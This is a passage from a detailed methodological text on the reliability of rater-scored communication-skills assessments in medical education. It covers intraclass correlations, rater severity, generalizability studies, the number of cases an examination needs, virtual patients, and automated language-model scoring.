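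The right form of the coefficient depends on how the examination runs. If the same raters score every learner and the school only wants a ranking, the consistency form is enough, because a harsh rater lowers everybody's score equally. If learners meet different raters, or a fixed mark decides who passes, severity changes results and the absolute form is appropriate. In *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, Möltner, Lehmann and colleagues (2020) analyzed a four-station OSCE for 300 students at Heidelberg. The coefficient was 0.65 when differences in examiner strictness and station difficulty were ignored, and 0.53 when both were counted as error.

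An ICC also depends on how much the learners' scores vary. Among Nakamura's Japanese students, the two therapists' average attitude scores in one scenario were 7.80 and 7.75 out of 8, but the ICC was only 0.58 because the students hardly differed. In another scenario, where scores for evaluating the patient varied much more, the ICC was 0.98. Nakamura and colleagues follow a common convention that calls values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.74 moderate, 0.75 to 0.89 good and 0.90 or above excellent. The "moderate" label would make the attitude raters seem careless to a reader who didn't check the spread of scores.

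The study also used a Bland–Altman analysis, which expresses disagreement in the units of the score. The average difference between two raters, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, gives a range that should contain about 95% of them. For total scores out of 32, the range was −2.35 to 2.71, so changing the rater would seldom move a student's score by more than three points.

### How rescaling hides severity

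Researchers sometimes rescale each rater's scores before comparing them, to remove differences in how raters use the scale. A common method subtracts the rater's lowest score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. Rater A's scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and so do rater B's scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Scores two points above A's would also become the same values. Rescaling therefore raises the ICC for absolute agreement to 1.00, from 0.83 when the raters differ by one point and from 0.56 when they differ by two. An analyst can still label the result "absolute agreement", but the rescaling has removed the differences in severity that this form of the ICC is meant to detect.

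The 3E formula instead divides every score by the maximum possible. A's scores would then run from 0.1 to 0.5 and B's from 0.2 to 0.6, so the gap would remain.

A high coefficient can coexist with a large gap between raters' average scores, even without any rescaling. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, Yousuf and Yousuf (2019) had an SP, a faculty member from the specialty and a faculty member from outside it score each of 32 trainees in obstetrics and gynecology in Karachi. The trainees completed six communication stations, including one where they had to tell a woman that her baby was stillborn. Correlations between any two types of rater were 0.84 or 0.85, and the ICCs were 0.90 to 0.91, which Yousuf and Yousuf call excellent. Yet the average scores were 49.2 from the specialists, 53.7 from the other faculty and 65.2 from the SPs.

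The paper does not name the form of ICC it reports, but the values are close to those for the average of two raters when differences in severity are ignored (a correlation of 0.84 becomes 0.91). If the published standard deviations describe the spread between trainees, I estimate that the one-rater ICC for absolute agreement between specialists and SPs would be about 0.2. SPs would be useful for ranking these trainees, but if SPs did the marking and the pass mark was based on the specialists' standard, nearly all of them would pass. Yousuf and Yousuf advise caution about using SPs in examinations that count, because SPs mark leniently.

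### From four raters to one

The reliability of an average and that of a single rater are linked by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of k raters = k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R)

where R is the reliability of one. Turned round, it gives R = (reliability of k raters) ÷ (k − (k − 1) × reliability of k raters). The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make their errors independently.

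In the SOPHIE trial, four third-party raters scored the recordings, with an ICC of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.93. In the preprint, Haut and colleagues explain that they computed it on the raw sum of the 18 items and left the SPs out, but they do not state whether it describes one rater or the average of four. If it is the reliability of the average, one rater alone has

0.88 ÷ (4 − 3 × 0.88) = 0.88 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 0.65,

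and the confidence interval for one rater runs from about 0.53 to 0.77. Two raters would reach 0.79, three 0.85 and five 0.90. If 0.88 already describes one rater, the average of four would have a reliability of 0.97.

Another result in the trial supports the lower estimate. The team compared each rater with the average of the other four people who scored the same conversation. The ICC in that comparison should be around 0.92 if single raters had a reliability of 0.88, and around 0.75 if they had a reliability of 0.65. The values for the individual third-party raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

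A school that copied the method but had one faculty member score each recording would get a reliability of about 0.65 for that conversation. Extra raters would not help with the further problem that learners do better on some cases than on others. Reliability also matters when testing a new rater. When errors are independent, a rater's scores cannot be expected to correlate with a reference rating more strongly than the square root of that reference's reliability, which is about 0.94 for the four-rater average and about 0.81 for one person.

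### The human ratings in the SOPHIE trial

The trial's 51 participants each held one conversation before their training or reading and one after, for 102 recorded encounters. Thirteen SPs, hired through an outside company, played the patients and then rated the participants. The four third-party raters were also actors, from the University of Rochester's communication course. The researchers obtained 506 of the 510 expected ratings.

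The SPs' scores correlated 0.68 with the average of the third-party raters' scores, so the two shared a little under half of their variance (0.68² = 0.46). The rank correlation was 0.67, the mean absolute error 0.15, and the ICC for absolute agreement 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.74). The SPs agreed with the other raters somewhat less than a typical third-party rater would (about 0.75, by the estimate above), but their ICC of 0.63 is within the range of the four third-party raters.

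Haut and colleagues normalized all these scores at the level of the rater before comparing them. The 0.63 therefore has little to do with whether SPs were more lenient than observers, as they were in Karachi. The error of 0.15 also cannot be compared with the 0.15 rise in the SOPHIE group's average score, because rescaling stretches the scores of anyone who used only part of the scale. Each SP rated about eight conversations on average. If the team rescaled each SP's scores separately, the worst of those conversations became 0 and the best became 1, however good or bad they were. If it treated the 13 SPs as a single rater, differences in severity among them remained and lowered the agreement. It is unclear from the published account which method the team used. The preprint reports no significant differences between SPs' scores, but with so few conversations per SP, the tests could have detected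 only a large difference.

The SPs did not know which group a participant was in, but they knew whether a conversation was the first or the second, and the preprint indicates that each participant met the same SP both times. An SP who expects improvement may rate the second conversation higher. The effect on the average is limited because four of the five ratings came from third-party raters who knew neither the group nor the order. If expecting improvement led every SP to add 0.10 to the rating of each participant's second conversation, the five-rater average would rise by 0.02. This would inflate the improvement in both groups but would not change the difference between them, unless participants revealed to the SPs what they had done between conversations.

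The trial's agreement figures are also a poor guide to what another institution would get from its own staff. The director of the Rochester course trained the SPs in the 3E framework and its rating scale, and the third-party raters came from the same course. Raters who have learned one school's idea of a good conversation should agree more closely than raters who have not.

### The view from inside the encounter

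SPs in Karachi and Rochester ranked learners in broadly the same order as other raters did, but results elsewhere vary. Yousuf and Yousuf cite an earlier Pakistani study of radiology residents in which SP and faculty scores correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5, which its investigators blamed on insufficient training and experience. Agreement also depends heavily on the form raters use. In a review of examiner bias, *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017) report that physicians and trained non-physicians agree well when they fill in checklists but poorly about who should pass, and that non-physicians misclassify up to a quarter of students. One possible reason is that raters without medical knowledge can't give credit for a question that rules out another diagnosis. That explanation applies less to a conversation about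 a patient's fears.

SPs have information that observers lack, and this shows most clearly in ratings of empathy. *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?* compared SPs' ratings of first-year interns, made right after the encounter, with those of two trained observers who later scored the recordings on the same 30 items. The ratings differed significantly on 21 items, and the SPs gave higher scores on 20 of them. Items about empathic and nonverbal communication had some of the largest gaps.

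The SPs' higher marks have at least two possible explanations. A learner's eye contact and attentiveness may register more strongly in person than on a screen. Yousuf and Yousuf cite research in which SPs gave higher ratings to students who faced them directly and nodded as they listened. In that case, the SP's mark is better evidence of how a patient would feel. But SPs may also be more generous to someone they have just met, and they have to fill in 30 items from memory. In another study that Yousuf and Yousuf describe, SPs recorded students' actions with 94 to 96% accuracy, and their errors more often credited something the student had not done (34.8%) than missed something the student had done (13.6%). Memory that errs in the learner's favor would produce the same pattern as a warmer encounter. The interns' study cannot separate the two explanations, because its observers differed from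 the SPs in training as well as in where they sat. If a score is meant to describe the patient's experience, replacing the SP with an observer to improve reliability could therefore remove some of what the school wants to measure.

### How much severity costs a learner

On the 3E form, a rater who marks one point lower than colleagues on all 18 statements lowers the score by 18 of 105 points, or 0.17, so the same conversation could get 0.64 from one rater and 0.47 from another. Gaps of this size between examiners are not unusual. Finn, Cantillon and Flaherty (2014), in *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors*, showed 12 examiners the same recordings of six first-year students in Ireland. At a station where students explained a prescription, the examiners' median marks ranged from 15 to 28 out of 40. At another, where students explained a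 planned endoscopy, they ranged from 16 to 39. The examiners had received no training for the task.

Zhang and colleagues report that examiner strictness accounts for up to 29% of score variation, a figure that also appears in a 2017 review they cite, by Chong and colleagues. It seems to come from a 2009 study of the mini-CEX, not of an OSCE. Finn and colleagues describe the mini-CEX as a workplace assessment in which a supervisor watches a trainee with a real patient.

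Estimates from actual examinations vary widely, and they are percentages of different totals. The most informative comes from the practical test that international medical graduates take before they can work in Britain's National Health Service. In *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, Homer (2022) analyzed 313,593 station scores that 862 examiners gave to 17,604 candidates in 442 sittings of this 18-station OSCE. Differences between examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variation in scores at a single station, and differences between candidates for 11.4%. When a single global grade replaced the detailed scores, the shares were 7.9% and 9.5%. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained.

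An average candidate would get 6.5 points out of 12 from an examiner harsher than three-quarters of examiners, and 7.9 from one more lenient than three-quarters. From an average examiner, a candidate weaker than three-quarters of candidates would get 6.8, and one stronger than three-quarters would get 7.7. At one station, then, the choice of examiner mattered more than the difference between a fairly weak candidate and a fairly strong one. Much of this evens out over 18 stations with 18 examiners, but not for a learner with one conversation and one rater. I calculate from Homer's variances that over the 18 stations the typical effect of the examiners falls to 0.23 of a point, while candidates typically differ by 0.83.

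In a six-station communication OSCE that Finn and colleagues cite, examiner strictness accounted for 44.2% of the variation, about four times as much as the students did. That total included differences between checklist items but left out unexplained variation, and leaving it out raises the percentage. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006) analyzed the clinical examination for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians and found that examiners accounted for 12% of the variation, also with unexplained variation left out. Calculated the same way, the figure for Homer's examiners would be about 47%. Percentages from different studies can therefore be compared only after checking what each total includes.

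Examiners can also agree closely. In Heidelberg, where senior students marked 300 younger ones, differences between examiners accounted for about 10% of the variation in marks, compared with 22% for differences between the students they marked. Supervisors also marked 135 of these performances, and their marks correlated with the student examiners' at 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the station. The stations mostly tested procedures such as taking blood, and the average score was 88%. At the Paris-Saclay medical school, *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* found examiner-related variance well below the limit that the Association for Medical Education in Europe recommends.

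### Drift, halo and bias

Each rater's severity is only partly constant, which makes it harder to deal with. Homer found that examiners who were strict in their detailed scores also tended to be strict in their global grades, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two, and Finn and colleagues cite evidence that strictness is stable over time. But it also changes within a day. Chong and colleagues' review describes an OSCE in which the first students to take a station averaged 3.27 percentage points more than the last, enough that two students who failed would probably have passed if examined in the morning. Other work in the review suggests drift in the opposite direction, with tired examiners missing errors and becoming more generous.

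Examiners also give a borderline candidate lower marks after watching several strong performances than after several weak ones, generally without realizing it. Agreement statistics can fail to detect a halo effect. If two raters both warm to a confident, well-spoken student in the first minute, their inflated marks for empathy and clarity will match, which raises the ICC.

Chong and colleagues report that when several examiners are present, the others follow the marks of the most expert or senior one. Agreement between raters is therefore informative only when they score separately.

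Evidence suggests that female students have a small advantage in communication scores, which could reflect skill, favoritism or both. According to the same review, both male and female SPs tend to rate female students higher on communication, and female students also tend to do better in this area. *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* (Schleicher, Leitner and colleagues, 2017) found that male examiners at five German medical schools gave female students higher scores for communication and for joint examination, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. Women scored higher with female examiners too, so better performance may explain some of the difference.

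The research on race is thinner and harder to interpret. The review cites a study in which examiners' gender, ethnicity and country of qualification together explained only 0.2% of the variation in candidates' performance. This is evidence against examiners favoring candidates like themselves, but examiners of all backgrounds could share a prejudice, which would leave no difference between groups of examiners. After studying failure rates among ethnic minority candidates in Britain's licensing examination for general practitioners, Aneez Esmail and Chris Roberts wrote in 2013 that they could not confidently rule out bias in how examiners had assessed non-white candidates.

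Accent may matter more in a test of conversation than in a test of suturing, but the review reports no findings on it. A rater who struggles to follow a learner's speech might give a lower score for clarity, which is arguably fair, but might also give a lower score for warmth, which would be unfair.

The best way to separate rater bias from learners' ability is to hold the performance constant. Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, trained 12 Heidelberg students to perform defined tasks at surgical stations and used them to monitor how examiners graded in a real OSCE. A similar design could have learners with different backgrounds and accents deliver the same scripted bad-news conversation in the same way. Any consistent gap in their marks would then come from the raters.

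### How well the remedies work

Schools usually begin by training raters. Chong and colleagues conclude that untrained examiners award higher marks than trained ones, and cite a program that reduced variation between graders at communication stations. But Finn and colleagues cite two studies, one of them a randomized trial, in which training did not reduce differences between examiners. The Karachi SPs had three hours of training, in which they practiced scoring a demonstration and discussed their ratings, but the scores they gave still averaged 16 points higher than those of the specialists, who had one hour of training. Teaching raters what to look for may improve how they rank learners without giving them a common idea of how many points a decent performance deserves.

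Written descriptions of each level on a scale are meant to give raters that common idea. Nakamura's raters had such descriptions, reviewed pilot videos together and met during the study to keep their standards consistent. Their average totals were almost identical, but the ICC for interview skills still ranged from 0.51 to 0.83 across scenarios. With only 20 students per scenario, the lowest value is compatible with anything from 0.10 to 0.77. Structured forms alone produced less agreement at the German schools. Schleicher and colleagues sent one reference examiner to score students alongside local examiners on the same checklist, and average scores for the same performances differed by as much as 10 to 15% at some sites. They also report very low agreement on Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly raters rank people. With two raters, however, a value of 0.16 would imply that they ranked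 students in nearly opposite orders, which is hard to believe, so the gaps in average scores are better evidence.

Adding raters is a dependable but expensive way to reduce the effects of disagreement. Averaging their scores reduces both random error and the effect of differences in severity, provided that the raters differ independently. Going from one rater to two raises the SOPHIE trial's estimated reliability from 0.65 to 0.79, while going from four to five adds only about 0.02. Where examiners' habits are known, a school can pair a strict examiner with a lenient one. Otherwise, a single strict examiner can have a large effect on pass rates. Finn and colleagues cite a 1974 analysis of the physicians' membership examination in which 46.3% of candidates passed when one examiner was on their panel, compared with 66.0% of the others.

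A statistical adjustment is cheaper, since it uses the scores that the school already has. The usual method is the many-facet Rasch model, which *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* sets out as

ln(P_x ÷ P_(x−1)) = B − D − C − H − F_x

P_x is the probability that the rater awards x points, and P_(x−1) the probability of one point less. B is the learner's ability, D the difficulty of the item, C the severity of the rater and H the difficulty of the task. F_x is the difficulty of getting from x − 1 points to x. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for a rater of average severity, the odds of the higher mark over the one below are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. For a rater one unit more severe, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. The model estimates all these quantities together from the full set of ratings, so its estimate of the learner's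 ability is adjusted for the rater's severity.

Raters' strictness can be estimated only if the ratings connect the raters to each other. If examiner A sees one group of students and examiner B another, low marks from A may mean a strict examiner or a weak group. *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency* describes two solutions. One is to use a large body of scores in which examiners and stations recur in different combinations, and the other is to have examiners from separate circuits all score the same videos. The SOPHIE trial has the second kind of link, because the same four people rated every recording. Its released ratings could be used to estimate, at least roughly, how strict each of the 13 SPs was relative to those four.

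Adjustment changes the result for a minority of candidates, mostly those near the pass mark. It changed the pass-fail result for 11% of students in the six-station communication OSCE and 6% of candidates in a Canadian chiropractic examination. In the physicians' membership examination, 2.65% of candidates who had failed on raw marks passed after adjustment. Adjustment can also change the pass mark. Homer used a related method on the British test and found a pass mark of 43.7% from adjusted scores, compared with 46.8% from raw scores.

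The model corrects only for severity that stays constant. The basic version treats a rater who gets stricter through the afternoon, or who is harsh only toward certain learners, as an average rater with noisy scores. Homer could not estimate such interactions because the same examiner rarely returned to the same station. After the adjustment, two thirds of the variation in station scores remained unexplained.

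## Working out how many cases a dependable score needs

Part of the variation that Homer could not explain probably comes from candidates who do well at one station and badly at the next. For example, a student who has volunteered in a hospice might break the news of an incurable cancer gently and wait through the patient's silence, but an hour later lecture a smoker who has come in about a cough. Even if five raters all gave her high marks for the first conversation and low marks for the second, the first set of marks alone would give the wrong idea of how she talks with patients.

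Researchers in medical education call this unevenness case specificity, meaning that a learner's performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another. It also occurs outside medicine. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan analyzes a California science test in which students did five practical tasks, such as identifying an unknown rock, and three raters scored every task from 0 to 4. The raters ranked the students in nearly the same order, but the order changed greatly from task to task. His figures imply that two raters' scores for the same task would correlate at about 0.84, and scores for two different tasks at only about 0.32. Even with perfect rater agreement and no other unexplained variation, the correlation between tasks would have been only 0.38.

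### Dividing the variation among its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each source of error contributes to a score. It extends the intraclass correlation, which separates learners from raters, to any number of sources. Each condition of the test that could have been different is called a facet, and the main facets of a communication examination are cases and raters. The examiners must decide which other cases and raters they would have accepted. A learner's universe score is the average he or she would get across all the acceptable cases and raters, and the examination estimates it from a small sample of them.

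The design determines which sources the analysis can separate. If every rater scores every case, the two facets are crossed. In most OSCEs each examiner stays at one station, so raters are nested in cases. With at least two raters at each station, the variation in scores then divides into five parts, known as variance components:

- Learner variance reflects lasting differences between learners' universe scores.
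- Case variance reflects differences in difficulty between cases.
- Rater variance reflects differences in severity between the raters of the same case.
- Learner-by-case variance arises when some learners do better on one case and others on another. This is case specificity.
- The residual contains raters' disagreements about a particular learner on a particular case, along with everything else that the design can't separate.

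A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components from real scores. Suppose 100 learners each complete eight cases and two raters score every conversation. An analysis of variance yields a mean square for each source, which is a measure of its variation that also contains the variation of the sources below it. Let the mean squares be 4.40 for learners, 1.20 for learner-by-case and 0.40 for the residual. The calculation works upward from the bottom:

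residual = 0.40

learner-by-case = (1.20 − 0.40) ÷ 2 raters = 0.40

learner = (4.40 − 1.20) ÷ (8 cases × 2 raters) = 0.20

These numbers are invented, but a learner component of a fifth of the total would not be unusually small for an OSCE.

### Choosing the number of cases and raters

A decision study, or D study, uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be. No new learners need to take part. When the same raters and cases serve everyone and the purpose is to rank learners, the formula for raters nested in cases is

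G = learner ÷ (learner + learner-by-case ÷ cases + residual ÷ (cases × raters per case))

With one case and one rater, the generalizability coefficient, or relative coefficient, is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.40), or 0.20. Using five raters for the same conversation reduces the residual to 0.08 but raises the coefficient to only 0.29. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.33, because the learner-by-case variance of 0.40 would not change. Ten cases with one rater each reduce both kinds of error to 0.04 and give 0.20 ÷ 0.28, or 0.71. Reaching 0.80, a common minimum for consequential examinations, takes sixteen cases with one rater each.

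In an ordinary reliability study, the average of the five raters of the single conversation would have a reliability of 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.08), or 0.88, because a study of one case counts the learner-by-case variance as real difference between learners. Haut and colleagues reported the same figure for the four third-party raters in the SOPHIE trial. It describes how reliably those raters judged the recorded conversations, and it is compatible with a coefficient of 0.29 for the learner.

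The difference is large in score units. If the coefficient were 0.29 for the trial's control group, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the standard error of measurement would be 0.13 × √(1 − 0.29), or 0.11. A learner who scored 0.47 could then plausibly have a universe score from about 0.26 to 0.68.

When a fixed mark decides who passes, the counterpart of the ICC for absolute agreement is the dependability coefficient, or absolute coefficient. It adds differences in case difficulty, as well as rater severity, to the denominator:

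absolute coefficient = learner ÷ (learner + (case + learner-by-case) ÷ cases + (rater + residual) ÷ (cases × raters per case))

The table adds invented values of 0.10 for case variance and 0.10 for rater variance to the example.

| Cases | Raters per case | Ratings per learner | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
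| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

A score based on five ratings is almost twice as reliable when the ratings come from five cases instead of one. If learners draw different cases from a bank, case difficulty also affects their ranking, so the relative coefficient overstates reliability even for ranking learners.

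The advantage of adding cases rather than raters varies. In the veterinary study by Read and colleagues, experienced raters using checklists would reach a reliability of 0.64 with two raters at each of four stations and 0.63 with one rater at each of eight, so a school could choose the cheaper option. For novice raters, the figures were 0.35 and 0.44. Learner-by-station differences made up 9% of the variation in the experienced raters' checklist scores and 24% in the novices'. The design differed too. The same raters watched all four stations, so a rater's opinion of a particular student stays in the score however many stations there are.

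### Coefficients from real examinations

*Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) updated a 1990 review by Cees van der Vleuten and David Swanson of examinations with SPs. The reliability coefficients ranged from 0.41 to 0.85, with most around 0.50 to 0.60. Examinees' performance varied between cases from the same specialty, and between SPs who had the same diagnosis but different complaints. Because trained raters using detailed checklists agreed fairly well (intraclass correlations of 0.68 to 0.79), van der Vleuten and Swanson advised schools with few raters to use more cases and assign fewer raters to each.

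Testing time is a more practical measure. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, compiled reliability estimates of 0.54 for a one-hour OSCE, 0.69 for two hours, 0.82 for four and 0.90 for eight. Oral examinations based on patient cases did about as well, at 0.50, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.90 for the same testing times. Each set of estimates comes from a single study, so small differences mean little, but the similarity supports the argument that the OSCE owes its reliability mainly to wide sampling of cases and examiners, and much less to standardization itself.

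Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, pooled 188 estimates from 39 studies. The average reliability across stations was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70. Examinations with more stations and more examiners per station had more reliable scores.

One published result looks far better than these. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, report a coefficient of 0.93 for the final examination of 278 medical students in Mexico City. Each student completed 18 six-minute stations, with one examiner at each. The examination ran in four versions at six sites. Differences between students accounted for 4.8% of the variation in station scores, while the combined student-by-station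 and residual variance accounted for 51%.

Those components don't produce 0.93. Learner variance was 17.65 and the combined error 187.37, so the standard formula gives

17.65 ÷ (17.65 + 187.37 ÷ 18) = 0.63.

A coefficient of 0.93 would take about 141 stations. The spread of the students' overall scores also supports the lower figure. The standard deviation was 5.7, which gives a variance of 32.5, and the learner component makes up only 54% of that. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues take their result as stronger evidence of validity than the 0.62 to 0.68 from several earlier OSCEs, but the recalculated value is in the same range. Station difficulty varied from one site to another (12.7% of the variation), and some of that variation may be examiner severity, since each site had its own examiner at each station.

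Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, asked whether five South Korean medical schools could safely cut their joint examination from 12 cases to 8. Over four days, 439 students each saw eight cases, and one physician at each case filled in a checklist of about 20 items. The relative coefficient was between 0.69 and 0.71, close to the 0.70 the schools had set as acceptable. The absolute coefficient was between 0.56 and 0.59.

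The study treated checklist items, rather than raters, as the facet nested in cases. Case variance measures only whether some cases were harder for everyone. It was almost zero, and Park and colleagues wrongly took this to mean that adding items to each case would raise reliability better than adding cases. Case specificity is in the learner-by-case component, which on the first day was 2.60% of the variation, against 1.45% for learners. Adding items without limit to eight cases would bring the coefficient to about 0.82 at most. The schools' own D study also supports adding cases. Eighty more items, ten in each of the eight cases, would raise the first day's coefficient from 0.71 to 0.74, while one additional case with 20 items would raise it to 0.73. Park and colleagues do have a practical objection to adding cases, since two more would require another 32 physicians and 8 SPs, while new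 checklist items cost little. They warn, though, that padding a checklist with trivial items weakens its validity.

### Whether communication needs more cases than clinical content

Most of the evidence suggests that communication skills carry over from patient to patient less easily than clinical knowledge does, even though a student who knows nothing about thyroid disease can still be kind to someone who has it. Brannick and colleagues found that interpersonal skills had lower reliability than clinical skills across stations but higher reliability within a station. This suggests that a rater forms a consistent impression of how someone communicates in one conversation, and that the impression changes in the next.

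*Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* (Baig, Violato and Crutcher, 2009) studied 39 internationally trained physicians seeking to practice in Canada. At each of 14 stations, an SP and a physician examiner rated the candidate's communication on the same 13 items. Consistent differences between candidates accounted for 5.4% of the variation, and candidate-by-case differences for 45%. The coefficient for all 14 stations was 0.62, and these components imply that reaching 0.80 would take about 34 cases. Another 45% of the variation came from differences between raters from case to case. Counting that and case difficulty as error, with one rater per case, would lower the 14-station coefficient to about 0.44.

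Candidates' marks for treating the patient with respect also varied across cases, with a consistency of only 0.25 from the examiners and 0.20 from the SPs. Almost everyone scored well on this item, with averages above 4 out of 5, which leaves few differences to detect. Baig and colleagues also suggest that the same item can mean different things in different cases. For example, avoiding technical language is a challenge when explaining an operation for appendicitis but a smaller part of the task when breaking bad news. They cite an earlier study by Gretchen Guiton and colleagues in which student-by-case differences made up 50% of the variation in communication scores over seven stations.

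The highest estimate of the number of cases comes from an Amsterdam study, *Reliability of consultation skills assessments using standardised versus real patients* (Reinders, Blankenstein and colleagues, 2011), in which pairs of teachers rated 176 recorded consultations by 53 trainee general practitioners. A coefficient of 0.70 would have required 30 consultations and three raters with SPs, but only five consultations and two raters with the trainees' real patients. This is surprising, because standardization is supposed to remove irrelevant differences. The result may be partly due to chance, since trainees averaged fewer than two SP consultations each and even fewer with real patients. Trainees may also differ more from each other in their own practices, where they know the patients and the routine, or differences between the practices' patients may have been mistaken for differences in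 skill.

Other results are more favorable to communication scores. Vu and Barrows report coefficients of 0.69 to 0.83 for SPs' ratings of examinees' communication and professional behavior across several cases. However, the coefficient over many cases can be high even when case specificity is strong. For example, the invented components above give 0.83 with 20 cases.

The table uses each study's results to estimate how many cases a relative coefficient of 0.80 would take.

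| Examination | Learners | Cases per learner | Relative coefficient | Cases needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg, mostly practical skills | 300 | 4 | 0.65 | 9 |
| South Korea, clinical content | 439 | 8 | 0.69 to 0.71 | about 14 |
| Western Canada, communication | 39 | 14 | 0.62 | about 34 |
| Mexico City, clinical skills | 278 | 18 | 0.63 (recalculated) | about 43 |
| Amsterdam, consultation skills with SPs | 53 | about 2 | 0.70 projected for 30 cases | about 50, with three raters each |

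The number of cases needed depends on the learners as well as the skill. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues suggest that their students had become more alike by the end of their training, which lowers a generalizability coefficient just as it lowers an ICC. A school could therefore get different estimates for first-year students and specialists, even with the same cases. Communication seems to need at least as many cases as clinical content, and probably more, but the studies disagree too much for anyone to adopt a number from them.

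### When a high coefficient describes only one station

The commonest mistake in this literature is to take the consistency of a scoring form for the reliability of an examination. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a set of items move together:

alpha = (k ÷ (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. If the items are the stations of an OSCE, so that each learner has one score per station, alpha is equivalent to the relative coefficient for those stations. Brannick and colleagues' figure of 0.66 is of this kind. If the items are the statements on one rater's form about one conversation, alpha treats everything that the statements share as if it were the learner's skill. This includes how well the case suited the learner and how much the rater warmed to him or her.

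In the invented example, suppose that 0.10 of the 0.40 residual comes from the statements varying independently of one another and the other 0.30 from the rater's general impression of the conversation. Alpha would then be about 0.90, while the generalizability coefficient for the same score is 0.20.

In *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017) studied 15 osteopathy students in Australia who went through five 10-minute oral stations, each with its own examiner. Alpha for the scoring form was 0.88, but the absolute coefficient for the whole examination was 0.53, and raising it to 0.80 would take 18 stations. Because each examiner had only one case, the researchers could not tell whether stations with lower scores had harder cases or stricter examiners.

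Nakamura and colleagues report an alpha of 0.82 for total scores on their occupational therapy form but say it should not count as examination-level reliability, because each student completed only one station. Baig and Violato are less careful in *Temporal stability of objective structured clinical exams* (2012). They report "generalizability coefficients" of 0.51 to 0.78 for six stations and treat values above 0.70 as adequate, but each figure is for a single station, and the design could not estimate learner-by-case variance. The mislabeling may have spread, since Trejo-Mejía and colleagues give the same range as the coefficients of published examinations and name Baig among the researchers who obtained them.

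### What a virtual patient changes

A school that adds a case to an OSCE has to recruit and train an actor, find a room and hire an examiner. A virtual patient case costs almost nothing to run once someone has written and checked it. If a learner completed all 24 scenarios in SOPHIE 2.0, with a different rater for each, the invented variance components would give a reliability of 0.86. The main constraint then becomes the learner's time. Sixteen 15-minute conversations take four hours, the length at which van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's OSCE estimate reached 0.82. Learners can spread the conversations over several weeks, but their skills may change in that time.

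Easily generated cases help only if they differ enough from one another. If a language model writes 50 variations on a lung cancer diagnosis, scores will agree across them because learners who handle one well will handle the rest well too. The learner-by-case component shrinks and the coefficient rises, but the coefficient then applies only to conversations about lung cancer. A school that wants to know how its students talk with patients in general needs cases that cover different emotions, relationships and kinds of decision.

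Software also makes it easy to have a learner repeat a case, which schools can seldom afford with actors. Repetition addresses a weakness in most OSCE studies, where each learner meets each case only once. The learner-by-case component in those studies also contains ordinary variation between attempts, such as the effect of a poor night's sleep. If scores vary as much between two attempts at one case as between two different cases, part of what looks like case specificity is instability between attempts. Practice effects complicate the comparison, since the second attempt benefits from the first.

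Estimating the variance components still requires human learners. Simulated learners can reveal faults in the system, but their designers choose how much they differ in skill and whether they perform unevenly across cases. In a reasonable G study, 60 or more learners from the intended population would each complete about eight varied cases without feedback in between, and at least two raters would score each conversation. Having all learners do the same cases gives the cleanest estimates. The results apply to that group, software version and form, so a major change to any of them calls for new estimates.

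### Why running the same rater again adds little

An automated rater can score a conversation five times in a minute, but averaging those scores is not equivalent to using five raters. Averaging helps only when errors are independent, and a language model repeats most of its errors when it scores the same transcript again. If it counts polite phrases as empathy, it will do so on every run.

Suppose the residual of 0.40 has three parts. Random variation between runs accounts for 0.10, the model's consistent error in scoring this conversation for 0.20, and a tendency to score this learner too high or too low in every conversation for 0.10. Averaging five runs reduces only the random part, from 0.10 to 0.02, so the coefficient for one conversation rises from 0.20 to 0.22. A thousand runs would also give 0.22. Five independent raters would give 0.29.

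Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the effect on a larger scale with simulated data. Three language models each score 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. Agreement between runs of the same combination, the usual check, is typically 0.93. But the generalizability coefficient for a single score is only 0.74 once differences between models and wordings count as error. Five runs of one combination raise it to 0.78, while three models with one run each reach 0.87 and two models with two wordings reach 0.88. Under Kishore's variance components, even an unlimited number of runs of one combination would raise the coefficient only to 0.80.

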